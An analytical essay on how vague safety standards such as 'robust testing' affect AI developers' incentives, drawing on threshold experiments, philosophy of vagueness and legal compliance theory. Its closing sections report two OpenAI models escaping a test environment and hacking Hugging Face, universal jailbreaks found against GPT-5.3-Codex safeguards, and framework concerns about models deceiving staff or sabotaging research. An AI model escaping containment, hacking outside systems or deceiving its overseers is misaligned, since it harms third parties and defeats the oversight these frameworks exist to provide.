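Publishing people's guesses about the threshold had the opposite effect. In some sessions, Tawhidul and colleagues displayed every student's guess on a shared screen before the group decided. When two to four contributors were needed, contributions fell from 32% to 22% of choices, and the success rate fell from 27% to 9%. When the range was one to five, contributions fell from 44% to 34%. They think that students doubted the motives behind the guesses, and they recommend giving people a single agreed source of information. A chat also lets people agree on what to do, whereas a list of conflicting guesses mainly shows them that they disagree. AI companies that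 publish competing estimates of how much testing is enough could discourage one another.

### From students to AI companies

With five to ten players, these groups are about the right size to represent the leading AI developers. The stakes are much less realistic, because players could usually gain or lose only a few tens of euros or dollars. Many gave more than self-interest would justify. A student may be happy to give up €1 to help strangers, but a company that delays a major product has to answer to its investors. Companies might therefore behave more like the self-interested players in the theory.

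None of the games included competition for customers, so a player who contributed had less money but didn't lose customers to the others. Because rivalry narrows the critical width, a range that is harmless in the laboratory could be wide enough to stop AI companies from contributing. On the other hand, companies have reputations to protect and deal with each other for years, while the students were anonymous and played for an hour or two at most. Which of these differences matters more is unclear.

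After each round, players could also see exactly how much everyone had given. AI companies can rarely compare their safety work so easily, since 400 hours of testing by one company may be worth more than 1,000 hours by another. An early contribution may therefore persuade rivals less than it did in the laboratory.

Every game also had a sharp threshold. The experimenters didn't always know the threshold in advance, or even the probabilities of its possible values, but a wheel, a ball or a computer eventually produced a number. No such procedure could reveal how strong "robust internal controls" have to be, so none of these experiments directly tests what people do when a requirement is vague.

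It would be difficult to design an experiment in which the threshold is vague and not just unknown. An experimenter could tell players that they will lose money unless their group makes a "substantial" contribution. But someone would have to decide which groups get paid, and the players would try to guess that person's cut-off. Their earnings would still depend on a sharp threshold in an unknown place.

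## If the line is vague, does any single contribution make a difference?

Unlike the players in those experiments, developers that have promised "robust" testing may never get a number that settles whether they have provided it. One of them might reason like this:

1. A single contribution never turns testing that isn't robust into testing that is.
2. A contribution is worth making only if it does that.
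3. Contributing costs something.
4. So it is better to withhold, whatever the others do.

The earlier dominance argument had the same conclusion, but this version doesn't depend on a large group or reckless rivals. When five developers know that the standard requires three contributions, the third plainly matters. If the requirement is vague, a developer can deny that the third contribution crosses a line, and likewise the second or the fourth.

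The argument works best for small contributions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, neighbouring items in a sorites series must be indiscriminable or only slightly different. An extra hour of red-teaming makes only a slight difference, but a company's whole testing programme might well take an industry from clearly inadequate to clearly adequate testing. If the borderline region is wide, though, one programme may take the industry only from clearly inadequate testing into that region, and a later one might take it from there to clearly adequate testing.

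### Tuck's reply

In *Free Riding* (2008), Tuck uses the sorites paradox to attack the idea of a negligible contribution. If one contribution never turns failure into success, then the earlier sorites reasoning about hours of testing also applies when we start from zero and add contributions one at a time. No number of them would ever be enough, which is false of any standard that people can meet.

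Amadae's review of the book, *Richard Tuck, Free Riding*, describes one person building a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. No single stone turns a few scattered stones into a cairn, so by the same reasoning the builder should never put one down. The builder has nobody else to free ride on, which suggests that the fault lies in the reasoning about small steps and not in anything about groups. Tuck's practical solution is that people get cairns built because at some point they judge that "enough is enough", even though they could have stopped a stone earlier.

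A developer could accept the absurd conclusion that no testing is robust, much as the philosopher Peter Unger argued in 1979 that there are no heaps. It would then have no reason to contribute to the standard, but it couldn't expect to free ride on the others either, since they would never meet it.

Tuck recommends treating a shared project without a clear threshold as if it had one. If the developers treat "robust" as requiring three contributions, the third developer has a reason to contribute whenever two others do. In Tuck's view, people who want a practice to survive are then playing chicken rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

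Amadae finds this part less convincing because Tuck never directly confronts the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the free rider problem. The five-developer example supports that complaint. If every contribution returns 0.6 to its maker and costs 1, pretending there is a threshold at three doesn't change what the third developer receives. Tuck has a good reply to a developer that thinks its contribution does nothing, but not to one that thinks its contribution does too little for the developer itself. Which objection applies depends on how vagueness affects the payoffs.

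### What four theories of vagueness imply for five developers

As before, suppose that meeting the standard is worth 3 to each of five developers and that contributing costs 1. Zero contributions would clearly fail the standard, five would clearly meet it, and one to four are borderline cases. The standard could then be made exact in five acceptable ways, by requiring one, two, three, four or five contributions. Philosophers call each of these a sharpening.

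On the epistemic view, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, exactly one of the sharpenings is correct, but nobody can know which. A developer that considers them equally likely faces the same choice as with an uncertain threshold anywhere from 1 to 5. A contribution returns 0.6, so withholding is better. The main difference is that research could never find the line. Golovko (2012) proposes using Williamson's view to solve the free rider problem. On that view, a contribution can be pivotal, but a developer still has a self-interested reason to withhold.

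Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe, hold that no sharpening is uniquely correct. On their view, a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The next table shows how much a developer gains or loses by contributing instead of withholding.

| Other developers contributing | If 1 is required | If 2 are required | If 3 are required | If 4 are required | If 5 are required |
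|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Every column contains a +2, so on every sharpening some contribution is pivotal, meaning that it turns failure into success. It is therefore true that some contribution is pivotal, and the first premise of the argument from vagueness is false. But nobody can say which contribution it is, because "the third contribution is pivotal" is true on only one sharpening. The claim that withholding dominates is also false, because on every sharpening contributing is better in some situation.

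But a developer has to act in one row of the table, and every row has one +2 and four −1s. Even if the developer knew exactly how many rivals would contribute, it would be neither true nor false that contributing is better. So although the argument for withholding has failed, no other argument has replaced it.

A third approach adds a truth value, "indefinite", between true and false, and assigns it to every borderline case, from one to four contributions. Suppose an indefinite result is worth 1.5 to each developer, half as much as clear success. The first contribution then gains its contributor 1.5 by moving the group from clear failure to an indefinite result, and the fifth gains its contributor 1.5 by moving the group to clear success. The second, third and fourth gain their contributors nothing. So there are two stable outcomes, one with a single contributor and one with all five.

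The group's total payoff is 6.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, but four developers would have to change at once to move from one to the other. If the developers are content with a standard that nobody can say they have failed, they may stay in the first case. The outcome depends on how much an indefinite result is worth. The game is a weakest-link game if such a result is worth nothing, and a best-shot game if it is worth as much as success.

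Finally, meeting the standard might be a matter of degree. With three contributions out of five, it would be 60% true that the testing is robust. If the benefit rises at the same rate, every contribution adds 0.6 for certain, and the developers are back in the Prisoner's Dilemma they faced when there was no threshold. On this theory, the first premise is true, because no single contribution turns failure into success, but the second is false, because a contribution is still worth something. A self-interested developer still withholds, but only because 0.6 is less than 1.

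The degree doesn't have to rise evenly. If it rose most with the third contribution, as the chance of success did in the earlier example with peaked odds, three contributors would again be a stable outcome. A vague standard can therefore give developers something to coordinate on if most of the improvement comes in one part of the range.

### Where the benefit comes from

The developers' benefit often doesn't depend on whether the word "robust" applies, though the argument so far assumes it does. If testing benefits them by preventing accidents, the benefit depends on how many dangerous flaws it finds. An extra week of work might find the flaw that would have caused a disaster, even if the testing was a borderline case of "robust" both before and after. A developer that withheld that work because it couldn't change the label would misjudge its own interests.

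Sometimes the label does matter, as it would if a government promised not to impose stricter rules on an industry whose testing was robust. An official would then have to decide whether the testing counted as robust. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* discusses a similar case from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time". One more day never seems to make a delay unreasonable, but if identical defendants had each waited a day longer than the last, a court would at some point have to try one and release the next. The developers would face a similar cut-off, so their problem would again be one of threshold uncertainty or ambiguity.

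So vagueness itself affects a developer's choice less often than the argument suggests. It matters most when a developer cares about the vague goal directly, because it wants to keep a promise of robust testing or wants the industry to be "safe". Then it can be indeterminate whether contributing achieves what the developer wants.

### Choosing when neither option is definitely better

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, illustrates this kind of choice with an example. A selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and someone called Omega will come out. The machine alters people so drastically that it is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha or somebody else. Alpha can spend $100 on a party now or invest it with a broker, who will later pay Omega thousands of dollars.

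Williams gives investing a value of 100 if Alpha is Omega and −100 if he isn't, and refusing a value of 10 or −90, respectively. If the machine instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, he could average these values to get 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. But in the original case there is no hidden fact to assign odds to. Investing is better on one sharpening and refusing is better on the other, and Alpha has no obvious way to combine them.

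A permissive rule called Caprice allows any option that is best on at least one sharpening. A developer could then contribute or withhold as it liked. Williams develops a stricter rule, Randomize, under which the chance of choosing an option should equal the share of sharpenings that favour it. He aims to work out a theory on which inconsistent choices in identical situations would make sense, not to prove that everyone should follow the rule. Isaac Levi proposed the more cautious rule of choosing the option with the best worst case among those Caprice allows. Williams also mentions optimists, who choose the option with the best possible result.

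Applied to the five developers, these rules produce quite different games:

| Rule | When a developer contributes | Result if all five follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average the sharpenings | Never | Nobody contributes |
| Randomize | One time in five, whatever the others do | One contributor on average |
| Best worst case | Only if all four others contribute | All contribute, or nobody |
| Best possible result | Only if nobody else contributes | Exactly one contributes |

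If four rivals contribute, a developer gets 2 on every sharpening if it contributes too. If it withholds, it gets 3 on four sharpenings and 0 on the fifth. Levi's rule therefore favours contributing. If fewer rivals contribute, the rule favours withholding, because contributing could leave the developer with −1. An optimist would withhold if four rivals contributed, because it could then get 3. If no rivals contributed, it would contribute in the hope of getting 2, because withholding would get it at most 0.

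If all five developers follow Randomize, nobody contributes about a third of the time. Their average payoff is 0.4 each, compared with 2 if everyone contributed. Randomize also counts how many sharpenings favor each choice but ignores how much is at stake on each, which seems hard to defend for safety. If success were worth 300 to each developer instead of 3, contributing would still be best on only one sharpening in five, so the chance of contributing would stay at 20%. A developer using averages would clearly contribute.

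Williams's theory helps explain why the argument from vagueness is so tempting. Suppose the line between robust and inadequate testing could fall at any of 10,000 hours. Any particular hour makes no difference on 9,999 of the 10,000 sharpenings, so somebody following Randomize would almost always judge that it makes no difference. But on every sharpening, some hour does make a difference. People may accept each step of the argument because it is nearly always acceptable by itself, and only notice the problem when they combine the steps.

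Randomize also needs a way to keep choices consistent over time. In Williams's example, the broker returns after Alpha has invested and offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. On the sharpening where Alpha isn't Omega, he should accept. But if he invests and then cancels, he loses $50 for nothing, whoever Omega is. Williams proposes that each choice rules out the sharpenings on which it would have been wrong, so once Alpha has invested, he should keep acting as though he will be Omega.

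A developer that contributed alongside two others would similarly have to treat three as the required number from then on, because contributing was its best choice only if the line was drawn at three. This puts Tuck's advice to act as if there were a threshold on a firmer basis, but only for each developer separately, since different developers can settle on different numbers.

Suppose B and C always contribute, A has decided that three contributors are needed, and D has decided that four are. A joins B and C to make three. D sees three contributors and joins to make four. A now thinks the group has one more than it needs, and stops. D no longer expects the group to reach four, so it stops too, which gives A a reason to start again. No combination of choices satisfies both of them. Each may think the other is unreliable, although both are acting consistently.

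Some developers may also feel morally obliged to contribute, and that obligation can itself be indeterminate. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) sorts the possible guidance for such cases into three categories and identifies the best version of each. A developer has no settled rule to adopt, and the choice of rule can matter more than how many rivals contribute.

### Shoppers, torturers and small differences

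Moral philosophers have long debated whether one person's act matters when only many acts together do noticeable harm. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) is the best-known defence of the view that it does. Kagan's main example is a shopper who wonders whether buying one chicken causes any suffering, given that the supermarket won't notice.

Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases then change nothing. If 67 people buy a chicken that day, any one of them could have stayed home and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. But if exactly 50 people buy one, each of them makes the difference between one crate and two. A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1-in-25 chance of causing an order of 25 chickens, which averages out to one chicken per purchase. Kagan adds that the trigger can be imprecise. A butcher who reorders after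 roughly 25 sales still has to keep up with demand, so the average stays about the same.

By the same calculation, a contribution in the five-developer example is worth 3 to the group, three times what the developer gives up. But Kagan's shopper is supposed to care about the chickens, whereas a self-interested developer counts only its own 0.6. It could accept everything Kagan says about small chances and still not contribute, while a developer that gave everyone's benefit equal weight would contribute.

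Some harms don't seem to have a trigger. Kagan adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a torture machine has a thousand switches with a different person at each one. Each switch increases the current so slightly that the victim can't feel the change. With every switch on, the victim is in agony, yet it looks as though no single person has made the pain any worse.

Kagan argues that this case is impossible. Asked "are you in pain?", the victim would say no with no switches on and yes with a thousand on. If no single switch changed how the victim felt, the answer would never change. So at least one switch must make a difference the victim can feel, even if it only changes a confident "no" to a hesitant one.

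He points out that this doesn't solve the sorites paradox, because a grain of sand can make a visible difference to a pile without turning it into a heap. The same distinction weakens the argument from vagueness. A company's testing could make the industry noticeably safer without moving it across any line between "unsafe" and "safe".

In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky objected that Kagan's argument can be read in two ways, and neither proves enough. If it is about the pain itself, it has the form of a sorites argument, and Kagan has assumed that the solution is a sharp boundary. The same method would prove that pulling out a single hair can make a man bald. If the argument is about the victim's answers, one answer must differ from the one before, but people's reports of pain may not match their sensations exactly. A victim who has to say yes or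 no will switch at some point, even if the pain increases smoothly.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks that Nefsky is wrong about the boundary but that Kagan still hasn't proved his case. He finds that the epistemic view, three-valued logic and supervaluationism all imply a sharp boundary between being in pain and not being in pain. But this boundary is in the use of the word "pain", and the victim might not feel any change there. Kagan had suggested that two neighbouring states might feel different when the victim compares each of them with having no switches on. Gunnemyr replies that it may be unclear where such a difference first appears, where the unclear cases begin, and so on without end.

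His point is useful for safety standards. Suppose Williamson is right and "robust" becomes true of a company's testing at exactly 1,204 hours. That would be a fact about how English speakers use the word, not a reason to think the 1,204th hour is more likely to prevent an accident than the 1,203rd.

### What a drop of water is worth

In *No Free Lunch* (2018), Barnett approaches the question without a sorites series. He imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase with 10,000 steps. The canteen on the first step contains one drop of water, the second contains two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller on the first step proposes that she move to the top and everyone else move down a step. She would gain nearly a pint, and the others would lose one drop each.

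If a single drop can never affect anyone's suffering, the proposal helps her and harms no one. But there would still be one traveller on each step, with the same canteens, so if they are all equally thirsty, total suffering can't have changed. Gunnemyr adds that they could repeat the move 10,000 times, supposedly reducing suffering each time, and end up where they started. Barnett concludes that a single drop can matter.

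The example also gives some idea of how much difference a drop makes. If the total doesn't change, the 9,999 small losses must together equal the one large gain, so the average drop is worth its proportional share. The same reasoning applies to 10,000 AI products that have had between one and 10,000 hours of testing. If an hour more or less never affected safety, swapping the products around in this way would make the world safer without any more testing.

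Defenders of the idea that drops never matter have a possible reply. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr 2021) reports an objection by Carlson, Jedenheim-Edling and Johansson, who question whether a group's suffering has to stay the same whenever each member's does. If it can rise while no individual suffers more, the proposal may have a downside after all. This position is strange, but even it implies that the missing drops do some harm to the group. With a shared safety standard, an impartial developer would want to avoid the group's loss.

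The average share is a less reliable guide when somebody knows more than the average. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the calculation that Kagan and others rely on. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), part of his argument is that supply chains have buffers, and a shopper who learned about them could become confident that the next trigger is a long way off. Kagan accepts a version of this. He would no longer object to buying a chicken if the shopper knew from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people would buy one that day, because the purchase would then make no difference.

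Engineers also often set safety standards higher than they think is strictly necessary, so a developer might have good grounds to believe that its own shortfall would do no harm. If a generous safety margin reduced the fifth developer's chance of being pivotal to one in twenty, below the one in fifteen that makes a contribution worthwhile for the group, even an impartial developer should put its effort elsewhere.

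But the five chances must add up to one, so if the fifth contribution is less likely to matter, at least one of the others is more likely to. The buffer also disappears if several developers rely on it. And with a new kind of AI system, developers may know too little about the real danger to be sure a buffer exists.

Brian Hedden raises a different difficulty, which is that a group, rather than one person, may trigger a success. *Brian Hedden on consequentialism and collective action* (2020), a summary of his work, defines a triggering case as one in which a first set of people acts without reaching the threshold *p*, but the total reaches *p* or more when a second set, of any size, also acts. If A's testing falls short by itself, but A, B and C together do enough, then B and C together trigger the success. This does not settle whether B's contribution would have achieved anything without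 C's.

According to Gunnemyr, Hedden also argues that some collective harms have no single triggering act because the outcomes are "on a par". Two outcomes are on a par when neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. One safety plan might rely on outside specialists and another on automated tests, with no common scale for comparing them. A slightly improved version of the first plan would be clearly better than the original but could still be on a par with the second. In a long series of outcomes, each could then be on a par with the next even though the last is much worse than the first. A developer in such a series couldn't multiply a chance by a benefit, because the benefit would have no numerical value.

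### How much a developer would have to care

Nefsky has continued to look for reasons to contribute that don't depend on changing the outcome, but she doesn't think that merely joining in is enough. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, discuss her example of a vending machine that sells $4 granola bars and gives no change. Two starving hikers need food. One passer-by has a $5 note, another has a $10 note and a third has only a quarter. The notes buy three bars and adding the quarter wouldn't buy another, so the third person has little reason to put it in, however generous the gesture might seem.

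Nye and colleagues argue that the strength of a reason to contribute should be proportional to the contribution's expected benefit. On this view, a developer with one spare research team would compare the expected benefits of the different ways the team could spend its time. It might find that another month of red-teaming a heavily tested model would bring only a small benefit, while work on a neglected security problem would bring a much larger one. Both would count as contributions to a standard that asks for "robust" safety work, which is one reason counting contributions can be a poor way to measure what a group has achieved.

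Proportionality also lets us calculate how impartial a developer must be to have reason to contribute. In the five-developer example, a contribution leaves its maker 0.4 worse off and gives the other four developers a total of 2.4. So a developer will contribute if it gives its rivals' benefits more than one sixth of the weight it gives its own. If the public also benefits, as it would from avoiding a large accident, a developer that cares about the public could contribute without caring about its rivals at all.

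Rivalry makes this harder. In the earlier example, where each contributor lost 0.8 in business to the other four, contributing leaves a developer 1.2 worse off and the others together 3.2 better off. To contribute, the developer would have to give their benefits more than three eighths of the weight it gives its own, and those benefits include the business they take from it.

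## When a developer's own compliance is borderline

A developer that doesn't care whether its rivals benefit may still want customers, courts and governments to accept that it has done its share, because they may treat it better if they do. But when the requirement is as vague as "robust", the developer has to decide how much testing to pay for before it knows how much will satisfy them.

Suppose an outside reviewer will decide whether a developer's safety work is robust. Passing the review adds 8 to the developer's payoff, and each unit of effort subtracts 1. If the developer knows that the reviewer requires 5 units, it does exactly 5, for a net payoff of 3.

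If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6, 5 units give a 50% chance of passing. A sixth unit makes passing certain, which adds 4 in expected value, so the developer does 6. But if the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, each unit raises the chance of passing by only 10 percentage points. That is worth 0.8, less than the unit costs, so the developer does nothing.

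| Possible cut-offs | Return on each unit inside the range | Best effort | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 5 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 to 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 to 8 | 1.33 | 8 or 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The average cut-off is 5 in every row, but effort rises from 5 to 8 as the range widens, then drops to zero. It drops before the return on a unit falls below its cost because the developer also has to put in the units below the range, which don't improve its chances.

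As with a group's threshold, higher stakes can reverse the effect. If passing were worth 12, the developer would do all 10 units when the cut-off could be anywhere from 0 to 10, twice as much as the clear cut-off requires.

### What a narrow miss costs

In this example, a developer that just misses the cut-off loses as much as one that did nothing. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) shows how much this matters. This working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, which preceded their journal article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), considers a firm that must decide how careful to be without knowing what a court will count as "reasonable care".

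Suppose a developer's product is expected to do $10 million of harm, and there is a 50% chance that a court will find the developer careless and make it pay for all the harm. The developer's expected bill is $5 million. One more precaution would cost $1 million and reduce the expected harm by $1 million, so society would just break even.

The precaution also makes an adverse verdict less likely. If the chance falls from 50% to 40%, the developer's expected bill falls to $3.6 million. It saves $1.4 million by spending $1 million, so it has a reason to be more careful than society needs. If courts are so unpredictable that the chance falls only to 48%, the expected bill falls to $4.32 million. The developer would then save $680,000, less than the precaution costs, so it skips the precaution.

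Calfee and Craswell express this as a general condition. Let *L* be the expected harm, *F* the chance of an adverse verdict, and *L*′ and *F*′ the amounts by which slightly more care would reduce them. At the level of care that is best for society, a firm has a reason to take more care if *F*′*L* is greater than (1 − *F*)*L*′, and less care if *F*′*L* is smaller. *F*′*L* is the firm's benefit from making an adverse verdict less likely, and (1 − *F*)*L*′ is the part of the reduction in harm that the firm ignores because it may escape paying.

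Some courts make a careless firm pay only for the harm that reasonable care would have prevented. A firm that falls just short of reasonable care then pays almost nothing, so it gains little by closing the gap. Calfee and Craswell prove that under this rule, uncertainty never leads to over-compliance. As long as the firm has some chance of escaping liability, it takes too little care.

Under the harsher rule, developers can be likely to over-comply even if courts are as prone to be too strict as too lenient. Developers who dislike risk are even more likely to do so. Under-compliance is most likely when proper care would reduce the chance of an accident almost to zero, because the expected harm at that level of care is then small. This is worrying for AI, since few people would accept more than a tiny chance of a catastrophe.

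Tightening the requirement usually makes firms more careful, but Calfee and Craswell find that it can make them less careful. In the reviewer example, if the possible cut-offs rise from 4–6 to 5–7, the developer raises its effort from 6 to 7. If they rise to 7–9, guaranteeing a pass would take an effort of 9, which is more than a pass is worth to the developer, so it gives up.

Regulators rarely pursue every violation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) points out that they often concentrate on the worst offenders, since those cases are easier to prove and may bring in more money. A developer that falls slightly short could then expect to avoid a penalty.

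A later article, *Probabilistic Compliance*, finds that firms tend to comply more when uncertainty is lower. That fits the bottom half of the table, where narrowing the range leads the developer to make an effort instead of doing nothing. In the top half, reducing the uncertainty lowers the developer's effort from 8 to 5, but it still passes every time and wastes less effort.

### Cutting a little at a time

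A developer that starts well above any plausible cut-off may not stay there. It might drop an hour of testing from each new release, and no single hour would seem to matter.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer has the same structure. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, a woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, at first too weak to feel. She can turn it up one setting at a time and collect $100,000 for each step, but she can never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so every step looks worth taking. If she takes them all, she ends up in unbearable pain and would gladly give back all the money to return to the start.

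The self-torturer, like the builder of the cairn, has nobody to free ride on, so even a developer without rivals could cut its testing to a level it would itself consider reckless.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that most human projects are "vague", meaning that no definite moment completes them. An author can always read one more newspaper article and still write her book, but if she read one whenever she felt like it, the book would never get written. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. The author must write enough overall, and she may write this afternoon even though the newspaper is more fun, but she doesn't have to write at any particular moment.

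If they are right, checking a developer's cuts one by one is a poor way to catch erosion, since an auditor might reasonably approve each of them. Comparing this year's testing with that of three years ago would work better. Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who remembers no earlier steps and expects no later ones. He ends up in the same pain without seeming irrational. A company is in much the same position if each team knows only about its own cut.

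Small risks can add up in the same way, as they do for a smoker who never sees the harm in one more cigarette. If each shortcut carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, 70 shortcuts would carry just over a 50% chance. Standard decision theory treats these choices as identical, so a developer with stable preferences should take either all the shortcuts or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this is too strict, because someone could sensibly take a few risks and then stop.

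The most common solution to the puzzle is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance. For example, a developer could decide never to do less than 2,000 hours of testing. This prevents erosion if the developer keeps to it. But once testing is down to 2,000 hours, the next cut will look as harmless as the previous ones did, so the developer needs some reason not to reconsider, such as a public promise or a regulator that enforces the number.

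Other critics doubt that there is a puzzle. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that the self-torturer's aim is graded, not vague, because she wants less pain rather than pain below some blurry level. A developer that wants fewer accidents could have the same kind of aim. As with Barnett's drops of water, the small losses have to add up to the large one, so if a hundred cuts save $1 million each but together add $300 million in expected losses, at least one cut must add more in expected losses than it saves. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their case for revising decision theory fails for most vague projects, including the self-torturer's.

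To act on this objection, a developer would have to measure what each cut does. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that the self-torturer could compare settings through repeated trials. She might describe one setting as "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, which is evidence of a difference she can't feel. Developers can collect similar statistics on common failures, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request. They can't do this for disasters that have never happened, so the most damaging erosion is the hardest to detect.

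### Reading a rule in one's own favour

The developer in the reviewer example estimates its chances honestly, but people with something at stake often don't. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. They guessed what a judge had awarded and then tried to agree on a settlement. Everyone read the same documents and could earn a bonus for an accurate guess, but each side's guesses leaned in its own favour. The share of pairs that failed to settle was 28% when students knew their side before reading, compared with 6% when they learned it only afterwards.

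This suggests that much of the bias arises while people interpret the evidence, and that they needn't be lying. A developer's staff who know which reading of an unclear safety rule would let them release a product could sincerely come to believe that reading is correct.

Survey experiments with several hundred students in Israel and the United States found that uncertainty about what a rule requires affected attitudes to compliance differently from uncertainty about whether it will be enforced. Economists usually multiply the two probabilities together, so their models could mispredict what a developer will do.

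Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying that the policy put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the capabilities in question. If a model had passed certain thresholds, Anthropic could have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but someone with a self-serving bias would probably say the same.

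A developer can still interpret an exact limit in its own favour if the limit's scope is open to argument. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, gives an example from xAI. The company's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

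A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A developer that does just enough to meet a known cut-off would get a score like that, but the score could also be due to chance.

### Two unclear thresholds in one release

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They are meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but it could not rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Despite the pressure Karnofsky describes, it adopted the safeguards as a precaution and called the decision provisional.

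OpenAI resolved two doubts in opposite directions when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including "High" and, above it, "Critical". In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking ability was High. But the model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's tests for that level, so OpenAI could not rule out that its ability was High and treated it as such.

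OpenAI's safeguards for customer use included automatic monitoring and identity checks for some users. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one part of these defences and found six universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get a model to produce forbidden material. The UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that its other layers of defence were strong enough to go ahead. The testing is borderline because it was extensive but its results leave doubt about whether the defences were robust.

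The second doubt concerned the wording of the framework. A High rating for hacking seemed to require safeguards against misalignment, in case a model that OpenAI was using internally deceived its staff or sabotaged their research. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it also had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes.

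The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore violating SB 53, a new California law that requires large AI companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

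OpenAI may simply have meant what it later said it meant. But the two decisions also differed in how much more OpenAI would have had to do to be cautious. It had already prepared for a High rating. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) quotes OpenAI as planning two months earlier as though every new model could reach that level. OpenAI's internal monitoring was less ready. The system card describes the monitoring as working after the fact, which would not have met the framework's requirements for internal use.

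Outsiders could also observe some of the safeguards for customers, but not how OpenAI used the model internally. So the company took the cautious reading where it was prepared and outsiders could check, and the narrow one where it was less prepared and they couldn't. Two decisions by one company aren't enough to establish a pattern, but they fit the reviewer example, in which reviewers put in less effort when the work is more burdensome or less likely to affect the verdict.

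### After the Hugging Face hack

The next dispute was over the Critical level. In July 2026, during a test, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Nolan reports that several experts thought the models had reached that level. OpenAI didn't directly answer whether they had and said it was conducting a review.

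Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the experts but conceded that the wording could be disputed. One route to a Critical rating requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this attack included the most severe kind.

Two weeks later, OpenAI took the cautious reading for a different model, Astra, which it was still developing. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating.

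As a precaution, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the hack and held back a larger training run until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

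OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Whether that is compatible with a promise to "halt further development" depends on what counts as development and on when OpenAI had specified the necessary safeguards. A company's compliance with a rule can be borderline even when the company accepts that the rule applies to it.

The hack had made a second mistake much more damaging for OpenAI, which may help explain why it was more cautious in August than in February. But the evidence was also stronger in August, since Astra got a perfect score on one hacking benchmark and broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. A company with no fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might still have reached the same conclusion.

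### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

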